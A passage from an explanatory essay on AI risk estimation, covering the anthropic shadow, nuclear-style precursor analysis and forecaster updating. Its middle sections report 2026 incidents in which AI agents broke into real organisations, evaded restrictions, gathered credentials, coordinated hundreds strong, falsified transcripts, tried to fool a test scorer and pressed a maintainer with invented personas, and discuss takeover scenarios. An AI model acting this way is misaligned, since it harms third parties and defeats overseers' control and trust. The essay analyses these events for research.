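| 0, because AI has not reached the dangerous level | 100 percent | 50 percent |

Someone who believed in a 50 percent yearly chance of a very large accident should now have mostly given up that belief. She can say that the world was lucky, but the chance of a record without such an accident was only 1 in 16 on her theory, while it was certain on the rival theory. The record is much less surprising for someone who believed in a 5 percent chance. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 53 percent a year, which is compatible with mostly rejecting the 50 percent rate, because a rate can be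 just inside the limit and still be far less probable than before.

The results change if a theory linked the danger to the amount of use. Suppose it implied an average of 0.05 very large accidents in the first year, then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 as use doubled each year. The total over four years is 0.75, so the probability of no such accident was e<sup>−0.75</sup>, or 47 percent, and a clean record lowers the probability of the theory from 50 percent to 32 percent. For the fifth year the theory implies 0.8 accidents, more than in the first four years combined. If that year also passes without one, the probability of the theory falls to about 18 percent. Such growth in use makes the past record a poor guide to the next year, but it also makes each new year without an accident more informative, as long as the theory's defenders don't respond by lowering the predicted rate.

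## Does having survived bias what we can observe?

If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that humanity survived, whether it was safe or only lucky. Some researchers conclude that we can learn little about the risk of extinction from the fact that we survived. They developed this argument for asteroids and volcanoes, which have a much longer record than AI.

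### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this effect. "Anthropic" here means "to do with observers" and does not refer to the AI company. We can find traces only of past catastrophes that still allowed us to exist. No geologist could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across hit the earth within the last million years, because the impact would have killed our ancestors. Ćirković and colleagues argue that people who rely on the historical record will therefore underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

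Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 500 have no eruption, 50 have one that people survive, and 450 end in extinction. Survivors look back in 550 of these histories and find an eruption in only 50, or one in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving it,

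true chance / chance given that people survived = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), calls this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It adds the complication that humans may owe their existence to some catastrophes. Only an asteroid within a narrow range of sizes would have ended the age of the dinosaurs in a way that led to us. This kind of selection could make an event look more common than it is, because every human observer would find one in the past.

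As *Q* approaches zero, the ratio goes to infinity. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They say the effect is limited to poorly understood hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from the earth's own past. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the surrounding galaxy, so the effect hardly changes that estimate.

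### An example with two theories

Suppose a hazard either could not have caused human extinction by now (the safe theory) or had a 50 percent chance of doing so (the dangerous theory). Someone starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely, then takes humanity's survival into account. Survival had a probability of 1 under the safe theory and 0.5 under the dangerous one, so the probability of the dangerous theory falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

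A defender of the anthropic shadow will object that an observer could not have seen anything but survival. Given that someone is there to look, survival had a probability of 1 under both theories. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of the dangerous theory stays at 50 percent, even if extinction had a 99.9 percent chance under that theory.

The two answers differ because the even odds come before accounting for survival in one and after it in the other. If there are 1,000 possible histories under each theory, people are still alive in all 1,000 of the safe ones but only 500 of the dangerous ones. If she takes survival as given, she should already put the dangerous theory at one in three (500 of 1,500) before she looks at any record. The record of survival then does not change her estimate. To stay at 50 percent, she needs a reason to give the two theories even odds after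 accounting for survival.

In *against anthropic shadow*, Toby Crisford compares this to Russian roulette. Suppose a player randomly picks one of two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with one bullet and the other with five. He pulls the trigger and survives. Although he could not have observed his own death, he should now think the odds are 5 to 1 that he picked the safer gun.

### The case against the shadow

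Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't hurt her. Both know the full history of eruptions on Earth. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is plainly evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack's evidence differs mainly in that he knows he is Jack while she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no way for that to affect what either should think about volcanoes.

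The shadow seems plausible partly because of a comparison with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the catch is no evidence about smaller ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the earth having had a great many generations of people is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

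He accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived, and everyone knows that the chance of surviving an eruption is 10 percent. One theory puts the chance of an eruption in each period at 1/2, and the other at 1/11, the frequency in the record.

- Humanity had about a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all 11 periods under the high rate and about a 39 percent chance under the low one. Survival therefore favours the low rate by a factor of about 280.
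- Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption has a probability of about 39 percent under the high rate and 10 percent under the low one. The count of eruptions therefore favours the high rate by a factor of about 3.9.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by 280 / 3.9, or about 72.

Someone who looks only at the count of eruptions will think the true rate is much higher than the observed rate. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

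A more general model in the 2010 paper points the same way. Ćirković and colleagues give the probability that observers exist and find *k* disasters in *N* periods as proportional to

*α*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *α*)<sup>*N* − *k*</sup> × (1 − *β*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *α* is the chance of a disaster in each period and *β* is the chance that it kills everyone. The value of *α* that makes the record most probable is *k*/*N*, the observed frequency, however deadly the disasters are. This is Thomas's result.

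If nobody has ever observed a disaster, the observed frequency is zero, which is too low for any disaster that can happen. This error doesn't depend on the observers having survived. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row and puts the chance of heads at zero makes the same mistake. The usual corrections for a record with no events, such as the rule of three, apply in both cases.

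Rose (2024) started an online discussion of Thomas's paper under the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and a reader named Will Howard tried to refute the paper there with a game. In each round a player draws a ball from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds, survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent risk of extinction. No survivor has drawn a red ball, so Howard thought that ordinary reasoning would make them all overconfident. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary reasoning gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection, though he had not proved that there are no exceptions. Players with safe jars are more likely to survive, and this offsets the misleading records of lucky players with dangerous jars.

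The dispute can matter less in practice than in theory. Thomas discusses Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's estimate of how often a collapse of the physical vacuum might destroy all the planets in a region of space. To avoid the shadow, they didn't rely on the fact that we have survived. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the earth formed about 9 billion years after the big bang. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the events happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas treats 13.7 billion years without a collapse as ordinary evidence and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

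### What each side has to assume

Jessica Taylor argues that neither of the two standard ways of reasoning about one's own existence produces the anthropic shadow. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were a random member of some group of observers, called her reference class, in whichever world is real. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers. Philosophers have argued for years about which assumption is right, because the two give different answers to many puzzles.

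Taylor applies both assumptions to the Cold War. If the war's chance of ending in extinction was equally likely at the outset to be 99 percent or 10 percent, survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1 on either assumption.

A calculation by a commenter in Rose's discussion applies this to the safe and dangerous theories above. One person lives in the first period, and another lives in the second unless extinction happens in between. Under the self-sampling assumption, the dangerous theory has a probability of 60 percent in the first period, because it makes a random observer more likely to live early. Under the self-indication assumption, its probability is 50 percent. Once humanity reaches the second period, the probability is 33 percent under both assumptions.

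The shadow can come back if there are a great many inhabited planets and all of them face the same unknown risk. Some planets will then have survivors under either theory, so the fact that survivors exist somewhere no longer favours the safe one. The result depends on how a person reasons about which observer she is:

| Assumption, with very many planets | Probability of the dangerous theory after survival |
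|---|---|
| Self-indication | 33 percent |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 40 percent |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after the danger | 50 percent |

Only the last row gives the full shadow. A defender therefore has to assume both that many other worlds share our risk and that people should compare themselves only with others at the same stage of history. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, points out that the 2010 paper never mentions reference classes, so it doesn't argue for such a narrow one. He doubts that any significant shadow exists. Scott Alexander thought this version of the shadow might be about as weird as the other puzzles about observers, which is a reason not to dismiss it completely.

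Thomas also has to assume something: that a person who knows an event has a 50 percent chance should be 50 percent confident that it will happen, even if the result affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of self-location reject this assumption, and he expects it to be controversial. But the critics have the better case, because people rely on this assumption whenever they reason about coins or the weather, while the anthropic shadow depends on a reference class that hardly anyone has defended.

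### Which AI events could nobody have observed?

Most of the AI record is usable even if the critics are wrong. In the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, an event that people are certain to survive has *Q* = 1, so the ratio is exactly 1. If an AI accident killed 8 million people, more than 99.9 percent of humanity would be alive to investigate it. Even if such an accident had a 50 percent chance of happening and, if it happened, a one in a thousand chance of leading to extinction, the shadow would change the estimate by only about 0.05 percent.

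Some existential catastrophes would also leave survivors to observe them, because the term covers permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction. If an AI system took control of the world and left people alive, they could observe that it had happened.

Suppose that under one theory of AI risk, there was a 20 percent chance that a very large accident that people survive would have happened by now, and a further 4 percent chance of extinction, while a rival theory ruled out both. Neither has happened, and the probability of that was 0.76 under the first theory and 1 under the rival. Someone who started at even odds should now give the first theory a 43 percent chance of being right. If she fully accepts the shadow, she ignores the histories that end in extinction, so she replaces 0.76 with 0.76 / 0.96, or about 0.79, and gives the theory 44 percent, which is one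 percentage point more.

Survivorship bias matters much more for a theory that implied a large chance of extinction by now and predicted no smaller accidents first. Threshold theories can explain the historical record without it, since they mostly predict danger later.

Survivors can also observe near misses. A theory might imply that a hazard had a 50 percent chance of causing extinction by now, and that people survive nine out of ten of the incidents it causes. For the fatal incidents to add up to a 50 percent chance, the hazard would have to cause about seven incidents on average, of which people would survive about six. Survivors should therefore expect to find about six near misses in their records, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 500. Even someone who fully accepts the shadow should treat an empty record as strong evidence against the theory. To keep the theory, they would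 have to claim that the hazard almost never causes incidents that people survive, and they would need separate evidence for that.

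## How should the AI incidents of 2026 be counted?

A near miss is strong evidence of danger only if it nearly became something much worse. Most faults in a complicated system could never have caused a disaster, so a long list of them may matter less than one event that almost did. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

### How the nuclear industry uses near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff read reports from nuclear plants and look for events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. They match the failures that happened to the accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the chance of core damage given those failures (NRC 1999). They call an event a precursor if that chance is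 at least one in a million.

A precursor need not involve any visible trouble. If a backup pump was out of order for a month but nobody needed it, the NRC would still calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that month.

Few events get that far. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which the staff dismissed 141 at the first screening. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 and that only 262 were precursors. Three of those, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, had a chance above 1 in 10 of leading to core damage.

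According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim is to estimate the combined risk from all American plants over a given period. One way to do this is to add up the probabilities, which gives the number of serious accidents that such a set of events would cause on average. The tally for 1969 to 2005 groups the precursors by probability, in powers of ten. If each had the lowest probability in its group, the total would be about 0.36 accidents, of which the three worst events would account for 0.30.

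Suppose analysts collect 40 AI incidents from one year and estimate the chance that each would have become a very large accident.

| Incidents (invented) | Number | Chance for each | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |
| Moderate | 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 |
| Serious | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| All | 40 | | about 0.11 |

Nine years like 2026 would produce about one very large accident on average, although the count of such accidents in 2026 itself is zero. The total depends almost entirely on how analysts judge the two serious incidents. If better reporting tripled the number of minor incidents, the list would grow from 40 to 100, but the total would still be about 0.11. If the analysts decided that the two serious incidents each had a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a very large accident, instead of 1 in 20, the total would fall to about 0.02.

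The NRC's staff can make that judgement because they know which pumps, valves and power supplies would have to fail before a fault could damage the core. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, so any probability for an AI incident is much closer to a guess. The method is still useful for AI because it makes analysts consider how close each event came to disaster, which a simple count leaves out.

### What happened

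The most serious known case is the Hugging Face break-in. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

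Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI then investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to the agents' behaviour, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR and Redwood did not check how far the break-in went, so the public account of the damage comes mainly from the companies involved.

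OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, in six of them, its models had broken into a total of three real organizations. In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic established these facts with Irregular, the outside company that had set up the tests. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

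The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, caught a similar problem on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious attempt, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI itself investigated the case, with help from the software platform GitHub, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

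Outsiders know much less about Meta's case. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited an unnamed source in reporting that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), but Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, found Meta's statement brief and vague. Google's models broke into three companies in May, as Willison (2026) notes, and Google confirmed this months later. Irregular ran the tests in both the Meta and Google cases.

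### One cause, seven cases or seven hundred agents

These events give very different totals depending on what someone counts.

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Failures of containment (at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI) | 3 |
| Developers whose models took part | 4 |
| Pairs of a developer and a tester | 7 |
| Agents or runs that took part | more than 700 |

The seven pairs include OpenAI's tests of its own models, Irregular's tests of models from all four developers, and AISI's tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has disclosed the cases at AISI and Irregular separately from the Hugging Face break-in, so adding up the companies' and testers' announcements will count some events twice. Victims can overlap too. Irregular found that models from several customers had attacked the same website.

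In mid-August, before Google's case became public, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* described the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" from the one Anthropic had announced. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website and left the internet connection open by mistake. Irregular has an obvious interest in a low count, but Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also traces the cases at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to Irregular's testing. The name clash can't explain every incident, though, because Anthropic's three incidents happened in three different scenarios and the clash affected only one of them.

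How to count the incidents depends on the question. If the question is how often testers accidentally leave a connection open, Irregular's mistake is close to a single observation, however many developers it affected. Four developers independently making the same mistake would have been much stronger evidence that testing is unsafe across the industry. But if the question is how models behave once they can reach real systems, each model is a separate observation, though they all faced similar tests.

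The Hugging Face agents were far from independent. About 700 took part, partly because they could read one another's messages and join an effort that the first ones had started. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorized actions but says they were not separate incidents. Most came from a single agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left.

### What is the total out of?

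A count also needs a denominator, the number of occasions when an incident could have happened. The models broke into real systems in about 1 in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's review, while agents took unauthorized action in about 1 in 12 runs in AISI's exercise. More than half of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the makeshift message board joined the Hugging Face attack, but that share excludes agents in the same tests that never used the board.

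At Anthropic's rate, the expected number of bad runs among AISI's 122 would have been about 0.005. The gap is large partly because the test conditions differed. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and its instructions had led some of them to conclude, wrongly, that the task could not be solved within the rules. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, where developers normally turn on safeguards that these testers had switched off.

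The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look. Suppose ten incidents happen every quarter, and companies find 10 percent of them in one quarter and 60 percent in the next. The reported number rises from one to six while the true number stays the same. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents dating back to April.

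The same problem affects the calm period before July. By June, Anthropic's and Google's models had already broken into real companies on their own initiative, but nobody had told the public. Anyone who thought then that AI was less dangerous because this had never happened would have been relying on a false record.

A fall in the count could also mislead. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. If break-ins become rarer in 2027, the models may be behaving better, or they may have fewer chances to break in.

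### What incident databases can show

Databases have these problems too, along with some of their own. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an online monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to write its summaries. The monitor has two entries for Meta's case. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records changes to the other company's systems and classes them as harm to property. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, but still classes the event as an incident because an attack took place.

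Meta's case appears a third time in the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's three break-ins share one entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which is dated 1 September although the break-ins happened between April and July. A chart based on entry dates would therefore put the earliest of them in the wrong quarter. It would also count all three as one event and Meta's single break-in as two or three.

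A database like this is good evidence that a certain kind of event has happened, and it can help researchers find cases to study. A higher total for 2026 than for 2025 would be much weaker evidence that AI had become more dangerous. If the total doubled while the use of AI agents tripled, incidents per use would have fallen by a third. If half of the new entries were duplicates or came from more thorough searches, the fall would be larger. The total also gives the Hugging Face attack the same weight as a trivial fault, which precursor analysis is designed to avoid.

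### Faulty set-ups or faulty behaviour?

Anthropic says its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to break into a target. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Irregular goes further, saying the case of the mistaken company name reveals nothing notable about any model's behaviour, because the website was easy to break into.

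This explains much of what happened, but not all of it. In all four runs that attacked the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its harmful package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only Anthropic's newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging, but accepts that three models in three different situations are not a proper comparison.

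The results of AISI's tests are harder to dismiss as a mistake in the set-up. Some agents acted without authorization even when they had the instructions they needed to finish the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was unclear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

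The explanation fits the Hugging Face attack worst. The agents found their own way past OpenAI's restrictions rather than using access someone had left open, and some of them wrote that the attack might exceed their permissions. OpenAI names several failures in the models' behaviour as causes, including cheating on tasks and refusing to give up on impossible ones.

Even an incident caused purely by a configuration fault belongs in a count of precursors. The NRC counts equipment failures because equipment will break again. Likewise, people will set up tests incorrectly again. The important question is how bad the outcome could have been once the fault existed.

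### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) thought the agents had wanted the answers to their test. But METR and Redwood found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had discovered a way to work out the answer to any task in the test, but they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

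This is a very narrow aim for so large an attack. It gives little support to the prediction that an AI would seek power for its own sake, and METR and Redwood found that the agents were rarely motivated to deceive people. But the narrow aim did little to limit the agents' actions. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AIs would seek resources in this way whatever their final goal.

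A more ordinary explanation is that the agents had learned to do it. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. If the behaviour came from one training process, OpenAI may be able to remove it, but if Omohundro is right, similar behaviour should return in new forms whenever a capable agent has a difficult enough goal. Testing later models, trained differently, on unfamiliar tasks could help distinguish the two explanations.

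The evidence about motives also has a weakness, because it comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning, and the agents were experimenting with ways to falsify their transcripts. METR and Redwood found false records of the agents' commands in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. These were obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

### Did the old warnings come true?

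People had warned for years that AI systems might take harmful actions nobody had authorized, and in 2026 some did. This is strong evidence against the view that such behaviour was impossible, but weaker evidence for any detailed theory of how it would happen. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had studied AI risk for years, yet in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) she lists five things she had got badly wrong. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but hundreds had cooperated, and some had risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

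Some people are reassured by the same events. They had feared that AI would go from harmless to catastrophic in one step, leaving nobody time to react. Instead, AI systems have failed visibly and done limited harm, and companies and governments have responded.

How much the 2026 incidents count against a sudden jump depends on the version of that theory. Suppose incidents like these had a 5 percent chance of happening by now under a strict version, in which AI looks harmless until it is catastrophic, and a 40 percent chance under a looser version, in which some trouble comes first. Suppose they had an 80 percent chance under a gradual theory, in which failures grow with capability. Someone who started with equal confidence in all three should now give the strict version 4 percent, the looser one 32 percent and the gradual theory 64 percent.

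The incidents count almost entirely against the strict version, which few well-known authors hold. Yudkowsky, for instance, expected warning signs from weaker AIs, though he thought most operators would misread them. OpenAI's conduct gives that expectation some support. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They cleared the board, and agents rebuilt it by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

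OpenAI now calls the attack a "warning shot". Cotra agrees that it was a major one and thinks it may also be the last clear one. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. To her, the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating people knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expected that agents would probably be able, within another six months, to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then draw in later and more capable models.

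That is one person's impression, and "halfway" is not a probability. A precursor analysis would identify what else had to go wrong. Suppose, as another invented example, that the attack could have led to a very large accident only if four more things had happened: the agents stayed hidden, survived attempts to remove them, gained control of something far more dangerous, and used it. If each had a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the chance of the accident was 1 in 10,000. If each had a 3 in 10 chance, it was about 1 in 120, so a fairly modest disagreement about each step changes the estimated danger about 80-fold.

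Better investigations could narrow this range. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outside researchers to find out after a serious incident, including whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

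The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that AI has entered the middle range that Barnett and colleagues predicted, in which it is hard to control but can't take over the world. Cotra's forecast implies that this period could be shorter than they expect, and the incidents so far can't show how long it will last.

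## Do forecasters change their minds as their theories require?

When a forecaster changes her mind, the direction and size of the change should fit the probabilities she gave beforehand. Researchers have tried to find out in advance what would change people's minds about AI risk, and the arguments of 2025 and 2026 show how forecasters responded to new evidence.

### Looking for evidence that would move both sides

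In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, which brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters. The worried participants, all domain experts, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Moving from the sceptics' figure to the worried group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

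After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other. The participants looked for cruxes, the questions resolvable by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

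A rational person can't expect her own probability to rise or fall on average, but she can expect other people's to change. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20 percent thinks a crux has an even chance of turning out "yes", and would move to 24 percent if it does and 16 percent if it doesn't. On average she expects to stay at 20. A sceptic who gives "yes" only a 10 percent chance expects her to end up at 16.8 percent on average. Each side can therefore expect the evidence to narrow the gap by moving the other side closer to its own view.

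The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40 percent chance. Much of their disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could do that much harm, which a few years of evidence can't settle.

The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the question about self-copying AI but don't answer it. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions and collected credentials, which doesn't show that an AI could survive on its own while people tried to shut it down. The question also stays open until 2030. Even after a clear "yes", most of the gap would remain if the participants reacted as they predicted. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how forecasters in general would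 react.

### Worry that people can foresee

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a mistake he had noticed in himself and expected others to make. People become much more worried about AI when a new model comes out, even though it is about as good as they had predicted. If they really had expected such a model, its release gives them little new information, so they should have been more worried beforehand.

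In his example, someone is 80 percent confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Her estimate today should therefore be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

If a forecaster says 10 percent today because the danger feels remote, and raises her estimate to 50 percent when the model arrives, she could have foreseen most of that change.

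A rational person can still sometimes predict the direction in which she will change her mind, because only the average change has to be zero. For example, if she starts at 42 percent, she might have an 80 percent chance of rising to 50 and a 20 percent chance of falling to 10.

People who think the danger is small may also have good reason to expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten would be deadly, so the risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. There is an 80 percent chance that they will see no sign, which would raise the risk to 10 percent but couldn't justify a jump to 50 percent. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should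 become slightly more worried as it approaches.

The chance that a rational person's probability will ever grow *x*-fold is also limited, to at most 1/*x*. A sceptic at 0.12 percent should therefore see at most a 12 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent and a 0.6 percent chance of ever reaching 20 percent. If she thinks she might well reach 1 percent after seeing a few more impressive models, her present figure is too low.

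Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that people would build the kind of AI that could cause one. Together these imply a risk of only about 8 percent if such AI existed. He realised he would be more frightened than that if he actually faced such systems, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

A person shouldn't always defer to her future feelings, however. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate now. Carlsmith also warns against changing an estimate slowly just to look consistent. If the old estimate was badly wrong, it is best to admit the mistake and make the large change at once.

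### A test for changing one's mind too much

Forecasters can also err by reacting to every piece of news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for this that doesn't require anyone to know what the right probability was. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero when she is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Since uncertainty can't fall below zero,

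average sum of squared changes ≤ *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability she started with. The two sides are equal if she eventually learns the answer.

Someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, and the squared change is 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50 percent and then moves to either 0 or 100 percent, so her squared changes add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

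Suppose a forecaster starts by giving AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance, which makes the limit 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Alarming news moves her to 40 percent, reassuring news takes her back to 10, and more alarming news returns her to 40. Each change is 0.3, so the squared changes add up to 3 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.27, three times the limit.

This suggests that she is too excitable, but doesn't prove it. The limit applies to the average over all the ways the news could have gone, and a rational person will exceed it in some of them. A rational person's total can be at least three times the limit up to a third of the time. Under Augenblick and Rabin's improved bound, a critic could reject with 95 percent confidence the idea that she is rational only if her total were above 1.64, which would take 19 swings of this size.

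The chance of her exact path is lower. A rational person at 10 percent has at most a 1 in 4 chance of moving to 40, and from there at most a 2 in 3 chance of moving back to 10. The whole path, which ends with a second move to 40, therefore has a probability of at most 1/4 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1 in 24. But a critic who picks a path after seeing it can make almost any history look unlikely, so choosing the measure in advance is fairer.

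The test is more useful when there are many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20 percent more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. They may have overreacted to new information or neglected what they already knew.

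It is much harder to show that someone has changed their forecast too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of avoiding one. If he avoids one, a rational observer's probability that he will win rises from 50 to 100 percent in tiny daily steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost zero. This test alone therefore can't show that a sceptic about AI who has barely changed her mind in years is being stubborn.

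### The timelines of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters pushed back their expected arrival dates for advanced AI during 2025, then brought them forward during 2026. The later dates come partly from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and the figures for the forecasting site Metaculus come from 80,000 Hours. In the table, an automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one that can take over AI research.

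| When the forecast changed | Whose forecast, and of what | Change |
|---|---|---|
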